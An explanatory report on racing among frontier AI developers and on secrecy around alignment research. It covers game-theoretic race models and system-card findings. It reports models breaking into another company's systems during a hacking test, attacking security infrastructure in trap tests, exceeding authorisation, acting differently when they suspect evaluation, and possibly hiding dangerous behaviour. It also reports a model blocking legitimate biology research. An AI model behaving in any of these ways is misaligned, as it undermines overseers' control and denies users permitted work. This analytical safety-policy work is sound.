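# Racing to Deploy AI Before Safety Testing Is Done, and the Case Against Keeping Alignment Research Secret

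## How AI models are tested and released, and the two claims at issue

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, answer questions, program and operate a computer. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models at or near the highest current level of capability. Before deploying a model, or putting it to use, the developer runs safety tests for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks, unwanted behaviour such as straying outside an assigned task, and safeguards that users can get around. Deployment can be external, to people outside the company, or internal, to its own staff.

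Frontier developers are in a race, a contest in which arriving first or staying ahead brings a reward that rivals lose. In December 2026 the leaders are OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 and Google with its Gemini models, while Meta and SpaceXAI also release large models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #77* (2026). Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind them. Many of these makers are Chinese, and in September Mozilla put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

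### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build and release a model. They collect and clean data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training they refine it for particular uses, partly by rewarding the outputs they want, and alternate between refining and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then add filters, tools and an interface, deploy the result, and continue to monitor and update it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training process for one family of open models in which evaluation runs throughout but the dedicated safety check comes last, when delays leave the least time.

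OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a good example of this process because the company described most of the steps. In July, other OpenAI models had compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to isolate its training machines and widen its monitoring, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It restarted one large run, meant for later versions, only on August 28. A developer that wanted to save time would keep the run going and make the security changes later.

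Internal use came next. OpenAI introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff may use it. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Automatic monitors watched all work in which the model used tools and could alert a person to stop it. These details come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.

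Internal deployment is probably the easiest place to cut testing, since no customer is waiting for the results and no outsider sees them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that companies run internal systems under fewer safety constraints than public ones, but concedes that this is speculative because outsiders have so little information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that what a company does with a model in-house also determines which products exist later, and how soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on November 30 that American law require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

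Before release, OpenAI had to establish how dangerous Astra's abilities were. The company's written rules, called the Preparedness Framework, rate a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on an existing benchmark of known flaws. Because parts of that benchmark might have leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI rated it Critical. Building a new test and bringing in experts is slow compared with running an existing benchmark, and a developer can skip both steps.

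The company also tested the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In a test scenario designed as a trap and based on the July incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI first gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. Six days after launch, it expanded the system card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, noting that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

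Outsiders also take part at this stage, and a developer can give them more or less time. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit evaluator METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. Hiscott and colleagues wrote that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow assessments of the model's capabilities. A bill now in the Senate would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), judge that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

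When a test goes badly, the developer can retrain the model and test again, or patch the problem and release it. OpenAI has done something like each. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to exceed its authorisation, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). When OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had weaker resistance to users' tricks, it adjusted what the model refuses and released it. The blogger thezvi called this repair partial in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

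More testing time does not always reveal more about a model. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Suspicion of being under evaluation appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Deployment can therefore run ahead of safety testing in two ways: a company may skip tests that exist, or it may run every test it has and release a model whose safety those tests cannot establish. Competition affects both, but only in the first case could a more patient company have run the missing tests at the time.

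### Alignment research and capability research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, researchers might train a coding agent to stop when a security check rejects its command, instead of looking for a way around the check. Capability research is work on making systems able to do more, for instance by letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers a math problem.

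Dual-use research improves safety but also helps to build more capable or more harmful systems. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and further training rewards the kind they prefer. This method teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, but it also turns a raw text predictor into something customers will pay for. Such research complicates any proposal to publish alignment results freely, because a rival may take the method for its commercial value.

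### Why two developers might both cut testing

The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. OpenAI gave up time when it delayed Astra. UA.News reported that Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other staff to follow. Anthropic also gives up performance, because Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, including legitimate ones, and an older model answers instead.

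Developers weigh this tax against the shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that would harm every developer and the public, whoever caused it. A developer bears only part of that harm, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a market failure. They argue that companies may have too little reason to prevent damage from AI because much of it falls on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for extra tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

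A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Developers A and B compete for a market worth 10. If both test fully or both cut testing, they release together and take 5 each. If only one cuts testing, it releases first and takes 9, leaving 1 for the other. Full testing costs a developer 1, which is the safety tax. Each developer that cuts testing adds to the shared hazard, so that A and B each lose an expected 3.

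| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −3, B: 6 |
| **A cuts testing** | A: 6, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by testing fully and 6 by cutting back on testing. If B cuts back, A gets −3 by testing fully and −1 by cutting back. A does better by cutting back in either case, and the same is true for B, so both cut back and get −1 each, when each could have had 4 if both had tested fully. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas. The table doesn't include harm to the public, which would make the result worse.

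A developer that cuts testing gains 4 in sales and saves the tax of 1, but suffers 3 in added hazard to itself. The trap disappears if that hazard rises above 5. At 6, for example, cutting would lose money whatever the rival did, so both developers would test out of self-interest. The incentive to cut testing therefore depends largely on how much of a disaster a company expects to bear itself and how much of the market it expects to lose by waiting. Formal race models work this out more carefully.

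Another solution is a common rule, meaning a limit or standard that binds every developer at once. In the table, a fine of 3 for cutting testing would be enough. A milder option is pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. After the summer's pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing across all frontier developers, rather than the ad hoc decisions to slow down it has had so far. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposing view in September, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026): "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning is the same as in the table's right-hand column, with countries in place of companies.

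Still, the table predicts that nobody will accept the safety tax, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both just accepted it. Perhaps they estimate that their own share of the hazard is above the tipping point, or fear regulators and customers more than the game accounts for. It is also hard to tell how voluntary their choices are, because the government is involved in releases.

### The two claims

The first claim is that competition causes frontier developers to deploy models earlier, or after fewer safety checks, than they otherwise would, because rivals stand to gain from any delay. The speed of a release is not enough to prove or refute this claim, because a careless company may release a model quickly even if it has no rivals, and a company that delayed a release might have delayed it longer without competition.

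The second claim is that a developer that withholds alignment results for strategic reasons can raise the shared hazard it meant to lower. Withholding means deliberately not publishing or passing on a result that could be shared. This claim is weaker than the first because it requires only that secrecy does more harm than good under some realistic conditions, regardless of how often those conditions hold.

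As the table shows, if A finds a cheaper way to make a model safe and keeps it secret, B goes on building a more dangerous model than necessary, and A bears part of the risk. A may still keep it secret for reputational advantage, which *On closed-door AI safety research* lists among the motives for hoarding safety work.

### Three kinds of secrecy

Withheld alignment results are easy to confuse with two other things that AI companies keep quiet about. An alignment result is a training method, test or finding that another developer could use to make its own model safer. A company can publish such results and still protect its lead. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that governments release the code, training procedures and evaluations they use for alignment while keeping their capabilities private. Evidence on withheld results is hard to get because outsiders rarely learn that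 an unpublished result exists.

Hidden capabilities are abilities, or whole models, that outsiders do not know about. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's November estimate of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic referred to an unreleased model that was newer than the one behind Mythos 5.2 but reasonably close to it in ability. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Theorists have studied races in which players cannot see each other's strength, but their results do not carry over to withheld alignment research, because learning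 a rival's strength changes how hard a developer races, while learning the rival's safety method changes how dangerous the developer's own model is at any given speed.

Hidden incidents are failures that a company has not made public. The August disclosure also included one. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, about 133 million of them by The Next Web's count. The public learned of it about four months after the gap closed. A rival that hears of such a lapse can look for the same hole in its own systems without doing new research. AI has little incident reporting so far, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason nobody can say how well current safety practices work. The best evidence on this kind of secrecy may therefore come from industries that have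 long reported accidents.

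## Formal models of why developers cut safety to arrive first

The payoff table for developers A and B left out how far ahead one of them is, how many others are racing, and whether either can respond when the other slows down. Economists and AI researchers have built games that include these factors. Such a game can show that a developer with certain incentives would cut safety, but only evidence from outside the model can show that real developers have those incentives. Most differences between the models' results come from different assumptions about the prize, the danger and the rivals.

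### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple game that many later papers cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill at building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety. The losers' precautions don't change these odds.

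A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can still win, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − D, and that is its payoff. If the follower accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

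s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower takes fewer and wins.

With a lead of D = 0.3 and enmity of e = 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, for a payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0 for accepting defeat. At e = 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40%. The follower then gets 0.3 either way: 0.6 − 0.3 by undercutting, or 0.6 × 0.5 by accepting defeat. Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead would. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team's safety, also capped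 at 1.

For a frontier developer, D would be its lead over its nearest rival. A company well ahead of everyone can use part of its lead for testing, but two companies tied for first have no lead to use, however far behind the rest of the field is.

The paper then draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five, because the runner-up in a larger field tends to be closer to the leader. Raising μ to 3 with two teams brings the chance down to 30%. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. (The risk also changes with what the teams know about each other's capabilities.)

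One weakness is that the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* objects to models of this type because a less hasty player could get lucky and deploy first. A small cut then only slightly improves the chance of winning, so it's less clear that two evenly matched developers would give up nearly all their precautions, though they'd still have a reason to give up some.

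### Why firms race at an expected loss

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, chance determines each team's capability, and the team decides only how careful to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Speed improves a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival.

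If more firms share the same total industry resources, more of those resources go to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Dziuda pointed out in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this weakens the usual case for competition.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

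Suppose, for illustration, that winning is worth 10 if no disaster follows, that a disaster means a loss of 20 for every firm, and that the chance of disaster is 50% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. A firm that stays out can expect −10, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance at the prize. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give each of them 0, but a firm that expects the others to go ahead does better by joining them.

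This could explain why a chief executive might warn of catastrophe and also spend billions trying to build the technology first. Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that companies may ask for regulation because a common rule would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety, even if they aren't especially public-spirited. But a company might also want rules that keep smaller competitors out, and the model gives no way to distinguish the two motives.

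More resources per firm, such as computing power, always bring AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that whether they raise or lower the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A cap on chips could therefore increase the risk in an industry of two or three developers, but might reduce it in a crowded one.

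### How much of the haste comes from the prize

A developer in these models hurries because it wants to beat its rivals to the prize and because it bears only part of the shared hazard that its own speed adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much each reason contributes.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. If capabilities advance more slowly, safety researchers have more time to learn before AI reaches each more dangerous level. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the potential gains of all three. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's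 odds of winning a commercial prize against a rival by 2.5.

Since safety's share is fixed, these developers can't cut safety research, but they develop AI faster than that research can keep up. The model therefore fits companies whose testing falls behind their AI systems better than companies that skip tests.

The calculation gives how much safer an extra month of delay must make the takeoff before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share to maximise the developers' joint payoff, the only loss from delay is that profits arrive later, so the developers accept a month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A developer acting alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires a reduction three times as large, 0.75 points. A month's delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which raises the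 required reduction to about 8.3 points, 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

When the developers race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6%.

Gan then removes the two reasons for haste one at a time. If a lottery awards the prize regardless of arrival dates, the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Gan also tries the opposite order. If each developer must first count all the hazard its own research adds, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds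 of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

| | Racing carries a 75% risk | Racing carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removing it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

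On average, the contest accounts for most of the gap if full-speed development is very dangerous, and for less than half if it is only fairly dangerous. In the 75% case, removing either reason alone closes more than half of the gap, so a regulator could act on one without first settling which matters more.

These figures describe scenarios and are not estimates of how long takeoff will last or how dangerous it will be. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model reproduced that share. The exercise therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for developers to race this hard, but not whether they do. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the 50%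 share an equilibrium. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, but those are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous.

Gan models the effect of requiring more safety work without limiting speed. When safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 25% for everyone, the racing developers raise capability research's share from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from serving customers. Risk falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects that September's White House accord, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

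A single developer's restraint helps only a little. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

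### Whether a larger disaster slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that developers racing to deploy AGI would not become more careful as the possible disaster grew.

Tan compares the payoff of the developer that deploys first, the leader, with that of its rival, the follower. Suppose that deployment costs 1, that the winner takes the whole prize, worth V, and that the AI has a 50% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each developer 10. The leader can expect 0.5V − 5 − 1. The follower can expect −5, because it faces the same risk of disaster without deploying anything. The expected disaster cost of 5 cancels out, so leading beats following whenever V exceeds 2.

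Deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. Between 2 and 12, each developer would rather deploy than let the other do it, although it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If the loss from a disaster is 100 instead of 10, the upper limit rises to 102 and the lower limit stays at 2. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which deployment is a mistake without delaying deployment. Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the way would not deter developers either, as long as the winner still took everything.

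Developers that trust themselves more than their rivals have even more reason to hurry. Suppose one of them gives its own AI a 50% chance of working and its rival's a 40% chance. With the numbers above, it would deploy first for any prize, however small, because it believes it is sparing the world a more dangerous AI. A greater fear of disaster makes such a developer deploy sooner. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and attributes such reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

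The algebra is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, at the same level of risk. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can preserve the peace, so the cost of war counts against striking first. Tan accepts this difference but argues that once an AI race is under way, the rival will accelerate by default. If holding back did change what the rival does, the disaster cost would no longer cancel out. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10 and a disaster cost of 20, a firm expected −5 from winning and −10 from staying out. If its withdrawal let the rival slow down and cut the risk from 50% to 20%, staying out would give −4 and become the better choice.

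The assumption that a rival's haste is fixed seems too strong for today's developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays this year, and companies release models in steps, which gives them time to watch each other between releases. The assumption is more plausible for a final, irreversible step.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms that react to each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

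Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs. In the paper's example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not. Each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for the chance that a disaster ends their profits, so they would have no reason to sign an agreement to slow down.

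Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In the paper's example, with a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races too and 0.3396 if it slows down. Slowing down lowers its earnings by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep it racing.

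Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the danger is so great that a leader gains from holding back for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing remains an equilibrium, but that does not guarantee safety. If the firms start far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Greater danger therefore favours restraint in this model, the opposite of what Tan found. So does faster safety research. If safety moves at 90% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing brings little extra growth. In the middle range, firms can sustain a safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other exceeds it. The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, which is harder when models are unreleased.

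*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier 2026 paper by the same two economists, reaches a similar result for firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, competition pushes them past the point where a monopolist would stop, but no further than a firm would go if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would not advance.

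### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often argue against slowing down by calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In a version of this argument made this year, Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes restrictions, said that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is far above 50%.

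*The AI Race is not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, replies that a much lower probability is enough. In its model, two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Winning is as good as losing is bad, and if both build, each has an equal chance of winning. Whoever wins may lose control of its AI, which is a disaster for everyone. The table below sets winning at 1, losing at −1 and disaster at −9.

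| One side's expected payoff | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses, the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At a 5% risk, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too, because 0 is better than −1, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a rabbit.

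The switch comes where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10% risk of disaster. If it is 99 times as bad, the switch comes at 1%. Ash's 50% would be right only for someone who thought disaster was exactly as bad as winning is good. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so the essay concludes that an agreement to pause should be possible by their own estimates.

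A stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium, can also end in a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second 2, and that a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%. Accelerating then raises its expected payoff by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, but if even one country accelerates, both bear an added risk. If the expected loss from that risk is below 2.4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 2.4, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, but mutual acceleration remains one too, because a country whose rival accelerates bears the risk whatever it does.

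Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases. If the rival has already accelerated, the added risk exists either way, and a country that also accelerates raises its own chance of arriving first from 20% to 50%, which is again worth 2.4. Each country will therefore hold back only if it is confident that the other will too.

Under the essay's payoffs, a side facing a 20% risk of disaster does better by pausing if it sees at least a 44% chance that its rival will pause too. At an 11% risk, just past the switch, it has to be 90% sure. An agreement may be possible in principle at that level of risk, but it would require very good verification, and the essay describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

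Disagreement about the risk makes the problem worse, because one unworried developer is enough to restart the race. A developer that puts the risk at 5% will build even if it is certain its rival will pause. A rival that puts the risk at 20% would prefer that both pause, but if it knows the other will build, it does better to build too. *Why AGI is not like climate change* likewise argues that the prisoner's dilemma lasts only as long as both players believe they can race and win, and that evidence and persuasion would have to change their minds.

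The dispute also depends on whether a developer's haste adds to the danger when its rival is already rushing. For Abraham and colleagues it adds nothing, because one accelerated programme causes all the added risk. In the payoff table for developers A and B, each one's haste added to the danger, so a large enough hazard made both test fully. The essay accepts that something similar can happen if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Several frontier developers have models in use today, and each can cause harm, so their hazards probably add up at least in part. The hazards would not add up if a single superintelligence prevented all later ones.

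Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one period, the returns from ordinary AI products matter more than the prize for getting there first. Each country can then keep the other restrained by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, provided that mutual restraint brings better returns before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. Once both think AGI is close, the threat loses most of its power to deter them.

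Formal models still often start with the prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round version between the United States and China, in which both would grow fastest by cooperating but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This version may fit two governments that each doubt the danger or expect to win, but it is a poor default for companies whose leaders put the risk at 10% or more.

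### What the results assume

The strongest results depend on most of the prize going to whoever arrives first. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive cuts the share of computing power developers put into research from 50% to 8%, lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 29, and lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. Making it twice as decisive raises the research share to the 95% limit and the risk to 81%. Sharing the prize also eliminates Tan's suicide region, but the follower would need a large share, about 45% with the numbers used above and a disaster cost of 10.

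*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a related remedy, in which firms promise in advance to share an enormous profit if they make one. This can leave both firms and society better off, even when the race is well under way. Abraham and colleagues point out that the assumption that arriving first brings an advantage could fail completely, because a lagging developer might benefit from the first one's efforts. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones, so the commercial reward for being first may be brief. Someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence would answer that today's market is weak evidence about that prize.

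The effect of adding developers depends on what a model holds fixed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources constant as firms enter, while Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. In Gan's main version, two developers put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% risk, three put in 50% and face 75%, and four or five reach the 95% limit and face 81%. This version divides a fixed hazard among more developers, so each one takes less of the harm it causes into account. If each developer instead brings its own full hazard, the share put into research can fall as more developers enter, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

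The models by Tan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Abraham and colleagues all have only two players. A pact that two firms could keep by watching each other might not hold if a third firm never joined, and none of these models includes that case.

The payoffs also leave out most of the people a disaster would harm. Gan's common rule maximises what the developers stand to gain, without counting other people's losses or customers' benefits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took losses to society into account. The omission matters most when the hazard is below their lower cutoff, where both firms prefer to race. A pact between companies would achieve nothing there, even if the public stood to lose far more than the companies would gain, so a government would have to impose any limit on speed.

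## The argument that withholding alignment research backfires, premise by premise

In most race models, a developer makes its AI safer by slowing down. By contrast, a developer can give an alignment result to a rival and still use it. Philosophers, AI researchers and contributors to online forums have argued for years about whether developers should share these results. The argument against withholding them has six premises. The first four are enough to reach the conclusion, and the other two describe further disadvantages of secrecy.

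In a hypothetical example, developer A finds a technique that cuts the chance that the first very powerful AI causes a disaster from 20% to 5%. A's rival, B, has a 40% chance of building that AI first. If A withholds the technique, the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. If A shares it and B uses it, the risk is 5% whoever builds the AI first. Withholding therefore adds 6 percentage points of risk, and A bears part of it.

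### Premise 1: Rivals will deploy anyway

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares AI developers to people racing through a minefield where a single mine could kill them all. A developer that moves too fast may cause the disaster itself, but moving too slowly may leave the lead to someone less careful. (Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.) *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argues that if enough teams are close to the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

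But a rival's speed can change. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms can hold each other to a safe pace. Both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays this year. If A could persuade B to wait, B's lack of the technique would matter less.

But withholding the technique does nothing to persuade B, since B can't respond to something it has never heard of. Even when one developer visibly slows down, its rivals may keep racing, though less hard, as they did in Gan's simulation. If the developers did agree to slow down, they would still need good alignment techniques when they started again.

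### Premise 2: Rivals will be less safe without the technique

B might develop its own safety methods, but it has more reason to fix some problems than others. Karnofsky argues that making an AI safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it robustly safe, and a different kind of work. A developer can train away the bad behaviour it notices, but this may teach the model to hide dangerous behaviour until nobody can stop it. Customers will complain about an agent that deletes their files, so B will probably fix that by itself, but they can't complain about a hidden tendency that hasn't yet caused harm.

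B might also discover A's technique independently. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a forum essay against withholding, argues for secrecy on the related ground that someone will eventually publish any idea that is correct and necessary for building AGI. The commenter calls it "a clear win" for a researcher to keep quiet until then, continue to work on the idea privately, and discuss it freely afterwards.

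How much this weakens the premise depends on timing. If B has a 50% chance of finding the technique before it deploys, the expected loss from withholding is 3 points instead of 6. Rediscovering the technique also takes time that B could have spent on another safety problem. Waiting to publish makes most sense for an idea that would help capabilities now but won't improve safety until later, and much less sense for a technique that B could use in its next model.

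### Premise 3: Rivals would adopt it

A rival may read about a safety technique and decide not to use it. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer that accepted this slowdown when its rivals did not could lose its lead. Karnofsky worries even if safety adds only about 10% to the work, because so many developers might try to build powerful AI without doing the extra 10%.

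If there is only a one-in-four chance that B uses A's technique, sharing it lowers the risk from 11% to 9.5%, rather than 5%. A small harm from publication could cancel out that 1.5-point reduction.

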